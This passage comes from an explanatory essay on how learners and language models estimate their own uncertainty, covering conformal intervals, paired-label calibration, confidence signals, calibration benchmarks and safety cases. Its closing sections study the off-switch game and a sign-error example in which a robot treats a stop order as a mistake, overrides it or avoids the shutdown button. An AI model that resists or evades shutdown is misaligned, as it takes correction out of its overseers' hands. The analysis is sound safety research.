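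Suppose a learner has 99 held-out residuals and a coverage target of 95%. It uses the 95th smallest residual as the half-width of its prediction interval. If the new observation comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, its residual is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 residuals. The interval misses the new outcome only if that residual has one of the five highest ranks, which happens 5% of the time. In general, with m held-out residuals and a target miss rate of α, the half-width is the kth smallest residual, where k is (1 − α)(m + 1) rounded up. For a 95% interval with fewer than 19 residuals, k is larger than m, so the interval has to be infinitely wide.

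This argument requires only exchangeability, which means that reordering the observations would not change their joint distribution, so it holds even if the model is wrong. The quality of the model affects the width of the intervals, not the coverage guarantee. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) proves that the most efficient method with this guarantee ranks outcomes by the inverse of their true probability density given x. A learner that doesn't know that density can still get the right coverage, but its intervals will usually be wider than necessary.

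Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over all inputs. With a large held-out sample, it would reduce the half-width of the flat line's 95% prediction interval from 0.62 to 0.58. Overall coverage would fall from about 96% to exactly 95%, and coverage at x = 1 would fall from 31% to about 21%. In a medical example from Barber and colleagues, a doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of the patients under 25.

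An average miss rate does limit how common such failures can be. If an interval misses 5% of outcomes overall, it can miss at least half the outcomes at no more than 10% of inputs, because otherwise those inputs alone would push the average above 5%. The flat line misses that often at about 4% of inputs. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, derives bounds of this kind for any conformal predictor, and tighter ones that depend on how much coverage varies between inputs. These bounds limit the proportion of badly covered inputs but don't identify them.

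### Coverage at each input

A stronger guarantee would be 95% coverage at every x. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem by Vovk, and by Lei and Wasserman, that shows this is impractical when x is continuous. If a method guarantees such coverage for every possible distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every x.

To see why, suppose the method has 10,000 observations and must produce an interval at x = 0.5. Imagine a second world that differs only in a tiny band around 0.5, where the outcome is always 1,000. If the band is narrow enough, the training data will almost certainly include no points from it, so the method will produce the same intervals in both worlds. The interval must contain 1,000 with 95% probability in the second world, so it must also do so in the first. The same is true of 2,000 and every other number. An interval this likely to contain any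 given number has infinite expected length.

Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker guarantee: coverage of at least 95% within every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A learner can achieve this by aiming for 99.5% coverage overall, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would make up at most 5% of it. For the flat line, the 99.5% target increases the half-width to about 0.76 and coverage at x = 1 to about 82%. But Barber and colleagues prove that no method with this guarantee can do much better than this crude one.

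The guarantee becomes more practical if it covers only groups the analyst chooses in advance. For example, the learner could compute a separate half-width for all x above 0.9 or below −0.9, and its intervals would then cover 95% of outcomes in that group. But the analyst has to suspect that the model does badly there, as with a specification test.

A learner can achieve coverage at each x if its model is correct. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the textbook interval for linear regression achieves this coverage if the mean is linear and the noise is normal with constant variance.

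Prediction intervals also combine noise with the model's error, and a larger sample doesn't necessarily separate the two. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) proves that, without assumptions about the distribution, estimating the median outcome at a given x is as hard as predicting the next outcome.

### Two answers to the same question

That result concerns data with one outcome per input. A second, independent outcome for the same input can separate noise from ignorance. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) illustrates this with X-rays. Suppose a model gives many scans a 50% probability of needing a cast. Every scan may be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell them apart. With one doctor's opinion per scan, half the labels are "yes" in both cases.

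With two independent opinions per scan, doctors disagree about half of the ambiguous scans but never about the clear ones. Let p be the true probability that a doctor says "yes" to a given scan. Among scans that receive the same prediction,

probability that both say "yes" = (average of p)² + variance of p.

Eckhardt and Lee used this formula to explain why separately written programs fail together. Both doctors say "yes" to 25% of the scans if all are ambiguous, and to 50% if all are clear. The variance of p is therefore zero in the first case and 0.25 in the second. This variance measures how much the model could still learn by telling the scans apart.

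*Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia et al., 2025) extends the idea to numerical outcomes. The covariance between two independent outcomes at the same input equals the variance of the true means among the inputs that the model treats alike. If a learner measures y twice at each x, the outcomes have a variance of 0.099 around the flat line and a covariance of 0.089. The covariance is the learner's error, and the remaining 0.01 is noise. The learner can separate the two without knowing the noise level or the shape of the curve. If it copied each measurement instead of repeating it, the covariance would be 0.099 and all the noise would count as error.

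Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, use pairs to train a model that reports its own ignorance. The model predicts two answers to the same question and sees the first before predicting the second. If it already knows the true probabilities, seeing the first answer doesn't help. The more its prediction changes, the less it knew. The estimated variance of the true probability of an answer is

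P(first answer) × [P(same answer again, given the first) − P(first answer)].

Suppose a model gives a coin a 50% chance of heads. If it knows the coin is fair, seeing one head doesn't change its prediction for the next flip, and the variance in the coin's possible chances of heads is zero. If it can't tell whether the coin lands heads 90% or 10% of the time, one head raises the predicted probability of another to 82%. The variance is then 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, the square of the 0.4 by which the original 50% prediction is wrong for either coin.

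Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, this variance equals the average squared difference between the model's stated probabilities and the true ones. For example, if the model gives a group of coins a 50% chance of heads with a variance of 0.0005, at least 95% of those coins must have a true probability between 40% and 60%. For yes-or-no outcomes, a held-out set of pairs can also correct a badly calibrated model and provide valid intervals for the true probabilities, without assumptions about how the outcomes were generated.

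The researchers tested the method on images that more than 50 people had each labelled. The models predicted what fraction of people would choose each label, so the researchers could compare the reported variance with the actual squared error. In a harder version, they added classes and scrambled the centre of each image.

| Method | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Reported variance, harder task | Actual squared error, harder task |
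|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, network sensitive to unfamiliar inputs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder task, but its reported variance didn't change. The variance estimated from pairs rose with the error.

The method can also work for text. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model to generate statements about the digits of π, and computed a confidence score by dividing the probability of a statement by its probability after the model had seen it once. If the model is calibrated, one minus the average score is an upper limit on how often its statements are false. For the 2,506th digit, which the model had not learned, "That's an even number" scored 0.53, about what we would expect from a model that has learned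 only that half of all digits are even. The limit held for most statements, but some malformed ones scored 10,000 or more, although a calibrated model's score can't exceed 1.

In another experiment, a model learned to cross a frozen lake by imitating experts who knew where the ice was unsafe. The model could see the unsafe patch only half the time, and ordinary imitation would have led it to cross at random when the patch was hidden. Each training pair contained two expert routes around the same patch, so seeing one route helped the model predict the other. When the patch was hidden, routes across the lake had low confidence scores, and the model took the safe way round.

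### What pairs leave out

Pairs let a learner measure its average error over the inputs it groups together. The flat line makes the same prediction everywhere, so a pair model that grouped inputs by that prediction would give a variance of 0.089 at every x, although the squared error at x = 1 is 0.444. Johnson and colleagues therefore interpret their failure probability as an average over inputs, not a guarantee for each one.

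Two answers per input reveal the variance of the true probabilities within a group, but not the rest of their distribution. Ahdritz and colleagues show that with k answers per input, the remaining discrepancy shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, study how accurately n pairs of answers can measure whether a model's reported variance is right. In the worst case, more pairs need not reduce the measurement error at all. But if the model adds a little random noise to its outputs, the error shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

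The answers must also be independent. If the second doctor sees the first diagnosis and tends to repeat it, ambiguous scans will look like scans that the model hasn't learned to read. It is more dangerous if all the doctors miss the same kind of fracture, because a model that predicts their opinions perfectly will appear to have nothing left to learn, although it misses the fracture too. Some outcomes can't be repeated at all. Ahdritz and colleagues note that a patient's health outcome, for example, happens only once.

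A weaker check is possible with only one answer per case. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) calls a model epistemically calibrated if, among cases given the same distribution of predictions, the average prediction matches how often the outcome occurs. However, a model can pass this check while presenting noise as ignorance. Suppose every X-ray is so ambiguous that either diagnosis is equally likely, and half the members of an ensemble give each scan a probability of 0% while the other half give it 100%. The ensemble passes because its average is 50%, and detecting the mistake would require a second opinion on the same scans.

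### Turning misfit into spread

A Bayesian learner can also change how it scores its posterior. Ordinary Bayesian inference, viewed as an optimisation problem, chooses the distribution over parameters that minimises

average of [−log probability of the data under each parameter value] + KL(posterior‖prior).

Because this formula scores every parameter value separately, the posterior concentrates on the best one as data accumulate. Lahlou and colleagues cite work from 2020 by Masegosa on how this concentration affects a misspecified learner's predictions of new data. White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, use a prediction-oriented posterior, which replaces the first term with

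−log [average probability of the data over all parameter values].

This rewards a posterior whose combined predictions match the data, even if no single parameter value does.

Suppose a learner fits only horizontal lines to y = x² and knows that the noise is 0.1. With 10,000 observations, its ordinary posterior for the height has a standard deviation of 0.001. If the learner instead scores the averaged prediction for each observation, the best distribution of heights is the distribution of x², because adding the noise then reproduces the overall distribution of y exactly. The standard deviation of the heights is 0.30, the same as the line's typical error, and it doesn't shrink as the learner collects more data, whereas the tempered posteriors described earlier would keep shrinking.

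Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes is designed to find individual models that predict well, while a prediction-oriented posterior is meant to make the combined distribution describe the data.

White and colleagues tested the approach on a polynomial and on a simulation of a contaminant spreading through porous ground. It described the uncertainty better than standard inference did. When they combined it with adjustable corrections to the physical equations, the parameter estimates in the contaminant problem were less biased. They call the work preliminary.

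A new scoring rule doesn't add any data, however. In the example, the outside information was the noise level. A learner that had to estimate the noise could mistake most of the misfit for noise, as happened with the flat line. The spread of 0.30 is also the same at every x, although the line's error varies. And the posterior was chosen to match the data it was fitted to, so a good match there doesn't guarantee good predictions elsewhere.

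### Learners that can decline to answer

In 2008, Li, Littman and Walsh introduced KWIK ("knows what it knows"), a framework that allows a learner to output "I don't know". For each input, the learner must either make a prediction or output "I don't know" and then see the outcome. An adversary may choose the inputs. With high probability, every prediction must be accurate to within a fixed tolerance, and the learner may output "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

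If there is no noise and the learner has a finite list of candidate functions, it can keep every function that fits the outcomes so far and predict only when they all agree. When they disagree, it abstains and requests the outcome, which eliminates at least one function. With 100 candidates, it abstains at most 99 times. The learner is in effect an ensemble, and the guarantee holds only if one of the candidates is the true function.

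If the true function isn't among those the learner considers, the learner can be wrong and never find out. Suppose the true function is y = x², but the learner considers only straight lines. It sees that y is 0 at x = 0 and 0.25 at x = 0.5. Only the line y = 0.5x fits both points, so the learner confidently predicts 0.5 at x = 1, where the true value is 1. Because it made a prediction, it isn't shown the true value, so it doesn't discover the error.

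In 2011, Szita and Szepesvári studied an agnostic version, in which the true function may not be among the candidates. The learner is given a distance D such that some candidate is within D of the truth at every input, and its predictions must be accurate to within some multiple of D plus a tolerance. With a finite list of candidates and no noise, it can achieve an error of at most 2D by keeping every function that is within D of all the outcomes so far. If the remaining functions' predictions for an input span no more than 2D, the learner predicts their midpoint, which is within D of the best candidate's prediction and therefore within 2D of the truth. If they span more than 2D, the learner requests the outcome, which must be more than D from at least one prediction and so eliminates at least one function.

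The guarantee becomes less useful as D grows. The straight line that stays closest to x² between −1 and 1 is flat at a height of 1/2, and its largest error is 1/2. With D at 1/2, a guarantee of 2D allows an error of 1, the full range of the curve. Szita and Szepesvári also found that learning can be much slower than in the original framework, even for simple problems.

D also has to come from outside, like the limit on bias in Armstrong and Kolesár's intervals. If the learner assumes too small a value, it may eliminate the best candidate. If it eliminates every candidate, that shows D was too small, but if one bad candidate survives, the learner will keep making wrong predictions without warning.

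### New inputs without labels

A learner often has plenty of inputs from a new situation but no outcomes. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on labelled daytime photographs to classify roads as clear or blocked. The developer then collects a million unlabelled night-time photographs and wants to know how accurate the classifier is at night.

Suppose a classifier is trained on labeled daytime photographs and then used on unlabeled night photographs. Two worlds could contain exactly these photographs and daytime labels, with every night prediction right in one world and wrong in the other. The classifier's predictions, its stated confidence and the disagreement within an ensemble would be identical in both, because they depend only on the training data and the photographs. Any method that estimates accuracy from this information must therefore give the same estimate in both worlds. Since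 the true accuracy is 100% in one and 0% in the other, the estimate must be off by at least 50 percentage points in one of them.

Garg and colleagues proved in 2022 that, without further assumptions, labelled training data and unlabelled new inputs determine a classifier's accuracy on the new inputs only if they also determine how labels depend on those inputs. For example, unlabelled photographs can show that the new images differ from the training images, but not whether the classifier labels them correctly.

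A suitable assumption can rule out the possibility that every answer is wrong, which may be implausible anyway. One common assumption is that the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 10% of dry roads and 40% of wet ones. If 20% of the roads in the training period were wet, its overall error rate was 16%. If unlabelled photographs show that 80% are now wet, the new error rate is 34%. This calculation needs labelled examples of both kinds of road. It also fails if wet roads have become harder to judge in ways the photographs don't show.

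A few labels can replace much of this reasoning. One labelled photograph from the night would be enough to distinguish the two imaginary worlds. With a random sample of 100 labelled photographs, we could estimate the classifier's average accuracy at night to within about 10 percentage points, as long as the roads it is used on later are like those in the sample.

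## How well do language models judge their own answers?

Nobody has yet checked a language model's answer to a new question, just as nobody has checked the classifier's answers on night photographs. Users still want to know how far to trust the answer, and researchers have several ways to get a confidence level from a single model.

### Five ways to read confidence

A language model already computes token probabilities when it generates an answer. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) average the logarithms of the answer's token probabilities. This average reflects uncertainty about both the facts and the wording. A model may put all its probability on answers that mean Paris but still divide it between "Paris" and "It's Paris".

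In the P(True) method, researchers show a model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and take the probability the model assigns to "true" as its confidence. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced the method in 2022, in early work on whether language models can assess their own knowledge.

A user can also simply ask for a percentage. This works with any model, including those whose developers don't release token probabilities.

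Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question many times, with some randomness in how it picks each word. The share of samples that give the most common answer is the model's self-consistency. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues tested in *Nature* in 2024, is the entropy of the samples after they are grouped by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If seven samples out of ten mean Paris, two mean Lyon and one means Marseille, the semantic entropy is 0.80 nats. If all ten mean the same city, it is zero.

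A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether the answer is right. Training it requires answers that people or another model has already marked as right or wrong, so it relies on outside information, as an error predictor does.

Researchers often compare these signals by their AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends only on how the signal ranks the answers, so a signal can have a high AUROC and be badly calibrated, or have a low AUROC and be well calibrated.

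### Why log loss produces calibration

Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to its preferred answers on some set of questions, but only 60% of them are right. Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce its average log loss on those questions by about 0.023 nats. Training consists of finding such reductions, so we wouldn't expect one this simple to remain afterward.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short derivation. Take the outputs to which the model assigns more than some threshold probability. Let a be the total probability the model gives them and b the frequency with which they actually occur. Now multiply the model's probabilities for these outputs by s, and rescale all its probabilities to add up to 1. The average log loss changes by

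−b log s + log(1 − a + as).

The slope of this expression at s = 1 is a − b. If a and b differ, a small change in s lowers the loss, so a model at a minimum must have a = b.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from tokens to meanings. They prove that a model's confidence in its most likely meaning is calibrated if and only if no remapping of that confidence would lower the loss. This does not show that training will find such a remapping. To apply one, the model must be able to predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues also assume that training finds every easily learned improvement, for which they have only partial proofs.

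Their experiments support the prediction. In more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, the researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly.

### Calibrated and ignorant

Base models with fewer than a billion parameters were also well calibrated, and calibration did not improve with accuracy. This makes sense, since even a predictor that uses only overall word frequencies is calibrated.

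Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that if a model is fully calibrated, the average entropy of its predictions equals its average log loss, so the entropy correctly predicts how badly the model will do overall. But that entropy includes both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and calibration doesn't separate them. Suppose 30% of a set of statements are true, and a model gives every statement in the set a 30% probability of being true. Its entropy of 0.61 nats matches its loss. Someone who knew the facts would have a loss of zero, but the model gives true and false statements the same probability, so its AUROC is 0.5.

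Language models can be well calibrated and still have a large hidden error. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated 45 openly released models, log loss on new text fell by less than 0.34%, so the models' stated probabilities needed little correction on average. But these models came from the same families whose members shared most of their reducible error, so there was still a great deal they had not learned.

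### What later training changes

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions, satisfy human raters or solve problems with checkable answers. Much of this training rewards whole answers instead of minimising log loss, so the argument for calibration no longer applies. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it, according to OpenAI measurements reprinted by Kalai and colleagues. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a Mistral base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than a version trained further on preferences between pairs of answers.

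The way developers grade models may also discourage them from admitting ignorance. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing is the best policy at any confidence above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model a threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects to gain

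p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p exceeds t. With a threshold of 90%, each wrong answer costs nine points.

Later training damages some signals more than others. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), cites evidence that models trained on human feedback can state percentages that are more reliable than their token probabilities. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy in models' internal activity, along a direction almost perpendicular to the one that carries their stated confidence. A model that sounds overconfident may therefore still have a better estimate internally. Developers can also train stated confidence directly, as *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) did. After that training, the model stated low confidence in most of the answers it still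 got wrong, and its reasoning was no less accurate.

### Recent models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to answer 200 unpublished four-option questions and state a percentage for each answer. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875, and lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but five models did worse than random guessing. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, and GPT-5 did better at standard reasoning effort (0.117) than at low effort (0.141).

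A model can get a better (lower) Brier score by answering more questions correctly or by estimating more accurately how likely each answer is to be correct. Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. Its confidence estimates for individual questions reduced that by 28%, to about 0.103. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, answered 70.5% correctly and scored 0.105, about 50% lower than the 0.208 that a constant 70.5% would have scored. One volunteer is a very small sample, but this person seems to have been better than Gemini at picking out doubtful answers, even though their Brier scores are almost the same.

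A quarter of the questions were about details that only someone who had been there could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The best models handled these well, usually stating 25% confidence and guessing right slightly more often than that. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was severely overconfident on a different kind of question, such as what the fifth word of a chapter in a well-known book is. Recognising that a question has no accessible answer is easier than noticing that one's memory of a familiar text is wrong.

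Ambiguous questions cause the opposite problem for sampling. If a model is asked to name a French river, ten samples may give ten different rivers, all correct. Semantic entropy is then high even though the model knows the answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite evidence from MAQA, a 2025 benchmark, that uncertainty estimates can get worse when a question has several valid answers.

Models can also show self-knowledge by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from October 2026, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and doesn't penalise refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. When it doesn't give a right answer, it gives a wrong one 11% of the time, which works out at about 59% of questions right, 5% wrong and the rest mostly unanswered. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy,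 68%, but a net score of 46, because it guesses far more often and gets about 22% of the questions wrong.

A low rate of wrong answers isn't enough, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon's rate is only 4%, but its net score isn't among the top three, which implies it gets fewer than half the questions right. Still, models have improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the first version of the test, the best models scored barely above zero, and the current version is harder because it leaves out questions that most models had learned to answer.

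A newer model can abstain less than its predecessor. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on factual questions than Mythos 5. It gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. In July 2026 the company also reported "a surprising number of cases" in which another of its models, Opus 5, confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

### The same wrong answer every time

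Sampling can't reveal an error that the model makes in every sample. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this limit of semantic entropy, and Tan and colleagues measured its effect by counting "self-consistent" errors, where the model's first-choice answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. On science and trivia questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller ones did, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Sampling therefore missed a larger share of the larger models' errors.

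Tan and colleagues then tested how well each signal separates right answers from the two kinds of error. The ranges below cover four models, each with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and two sets of questions.

| Signal | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
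| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same set of questions | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |

Of the three signals that need no training, semantic entropy detects errors best when they vary between samples and worst when the model repeats the same error. Its failure in the right-hand column is almost guaranteed, because Tan and colleagues selected errors that agree across samples. It can even fall below chance, because some correct answers vary slightly between samples and so look less certain than the errors. The decline of the other signals is more informative, because P(True) and the probe also do badly on these errors even though the selection doesn't require them to.

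Self-consistent errors can be common on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, with 50 samples per question in each run. On the science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those, or about 37% of all cases. The majority answer was right 52% of the time when agreement was this high and, by my arithmetic from these figures, about 35% of the time when it was lower. Agreement was therefore some evidence that an answer was right, but far too little to justify accepting it automatically.

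GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate as GPT-4.1 but less consistent, which made its agreement a better guide to whether an answer was right. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the share of wrong answers among its high-agreement cases from 39% to 28%. The runs came from students who wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model version. Ding repeated the main comparison with a fixed version and prompt, and again found that GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the mini model but no more accurate. Some of the agreement arose because the models favoured options in certain positions.

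A language model can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when it knows the right one. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, first found facts that three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters could reliably state when asked directly. They then put the same questions in other settings that led the models into error. Between 9% and 43% of the resulting errors came with high certainty. Sampling more answers to the same prompt would not expose such an error, but rewording the question might, because the model answers the direct version correctly. But a model that has learned something false may repeat it however the question is worded.

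### What reasoning does to errors

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of this reasoning with two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing the weights. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong samples give the same answer. For example, if three wrong samples give 7 and a fourth gives 9, three of the six pairs match, so the probability is 50%.

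| Test | Model size | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 8 billion | 38% | 51% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 32 billion | 30% | 49% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 8 billion | 65% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 32 billion | 61% | 74% |

The figure rose in all ten comparisons, across five tests. Models that reason get more problems right, so the wrong answers in the two columns come partly from different problems. But the figure also rose in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could restrict to problems on which both versions made at least two errors.

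Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from an average of 37% to 14%. Users therefore get more right answers, but if they rely on disagreement as a warning, it is less likely to alert them to each error that remains. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding that training for reasoning can make models worse at declining unanswerable questions.

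Althoubi's results also show that, in the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability for the tokens of the final answer predicted a right answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on. Anyone who tuned a confidence threshold with reasoning off and then used it with reasoning on would have tended to trust the wrong answers.

A confidence signal with a high AUROC may not improve decisions. Across 280 combinations of method, model and test, Althoubi weighted each sample's vote by its confidence. No combination reliably beat a plain majority vote, and the weighted vote picked the majority's answer 98.5% of the time. A likely reason is that AUROC compares answers to different questions. A signal can therefore score well by separating easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help when voting between answers to the same question.

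### Whose knowledge does a probe use?

In Tan and colleagues' test, the probes did best on self-consistent errors, so the models' internal activity contains information that their samples don't show. But when the probe was trained on one set of questions and tested on the other, its AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.79. An AUROC of 0.75 means that the probe rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen right one a quarter of the time. Simhi and colleagues trained probes specifically on confident errors about known facts, and these beat existing methods by only 1% to 5%.

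Adding a second model helped more. Tan and colleagues gave the first model's answer to a different model, trained a probe on the second model's activity, and combined the two probes' scores. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors in every case, to between 0.79 and 0.88 for probes tested on a new set of questions. The method works because models often differ in which errors they make consistently. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, the larger Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Other tests have found much more overlap between models.

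Tan and colleagues checked the answers of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on science questions. The model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.83. When they added the 72-billion-parameter version as a second model, the AUROC rose to 0.87, and the best combination gave the smaller model's probe no weight. The improvement came from having a more capable model check a weaker one, which isn't possible for the most capable model.

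## How much can a safety case rest on a model's self-assessment?

A developer about to release its most capable model has no better model to check it with, so the argument for release may have to use the model's own estimates of its reliability. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examine one about cyberattacks. Its main claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The case divides this into two narrower claims, that the system wouldn't help attackers who use conventional methods and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Both need supporting evidence, such as test results.

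If every part of an argument has to be true, the doubts about each part add up. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-component fragment of this safety case and found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each component, since seven doubts of 0.7% total 4.9%. They expect such confidence to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future. Frontier AI also lacks standards like those in the car and aircraft industries for how much assurance is enough for a given risk.

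A developer could use a model's self-assessment in at least three safety arguments: that the system defers to people when it is unsure, that it calculates a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm, or that several models must agree before it acts. Each argument can be logically valid and still fail because of an assumption the model can't check.

### Deferring when unsure

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot considers an action without knowing its value to a human, u. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. The human knows u and allows the action only if u is positive.

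Write E for an average under the robot's beliefs. Acting is worth E[u], and waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)], because the human blocks every harmful action. The robot's incentive to wait is therefore

E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0).

The robot's incentive to wait can't be negative, because max(u, 0) is never less than u or 0. If the robot expects the action to be good (E[u] > 0), the incentive equals E[max(u, 0) − u]. The bracketed term is zero when u is positive and −u when u is negative, so the incentive comes entirely from the harm the robot believes it might do by not waiting.

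Suppose the robot's belief about u is a normal distribution with a mean of 1. The right-hand column below is for a human who makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, whatever the stakes.

| Standard deviation of the belief | Incentive to wait, human never errs | Incentive to wait, human errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.396 | 0.306 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.046 |
| 0.25 | 0.000002 | −0.050 |

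The true value of u doesn't enter the calculation, so every number in the table would be the same even if u were really -10. A misspecified learner's belief still narrows as data accumulate, so more data can remove the robot's incentive to wait without making its belief any more accurate. If the human sometimes errs, the robot would eventually prefer to act without asking.

That preference is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

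A designer could make the robot less certain on purpose, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes it less useful, particularly when it has many actions to choose from. They also note that a robot with another source of information about u might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. They left misspecification to future work.

A rule that refers only low-agreement answers to a person can miss many of a language model's errors. In Ding's data, nearly half of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers to science questions were wrong, and this rule would have referred none of them.

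### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of misspecification in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the human knows. A safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action either gains 2 or loses 50. Only the human knows θ. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

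The faulty robot is as uncertain about θ as a working one, but this doesn't help, because the risky action looks better to it than the safe one for either value. It has to treat an order to stop as a mistake, since no value of θ in its model would justify one. It gave the true loss of 50 a prior probability of zero. In the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and θ is 1, the robot ignores the human and loses 50. Averaged over all cases, this is a loss of 2.5, more than the other cases can add to its average earnings.

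A shutdown button doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem still holds, but it assumes that the robot's beliefs follow from a correct prior and reward function. Carey objects that people need a shutdown button most when that assumption has failed.

Programming the robot to obey the button unconditionally raises the average value of the game to 0.9, until the robot finds a way to avoid situations in which anyone can press the button. If the designer rewards the robot for shutting down, it may shut down even when it is working properly. Carey also tries making the robot indifferent to shutdown. One version succeeds if avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it leaves the robot slightly better off. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even if the rest of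 the system is badly wrong.

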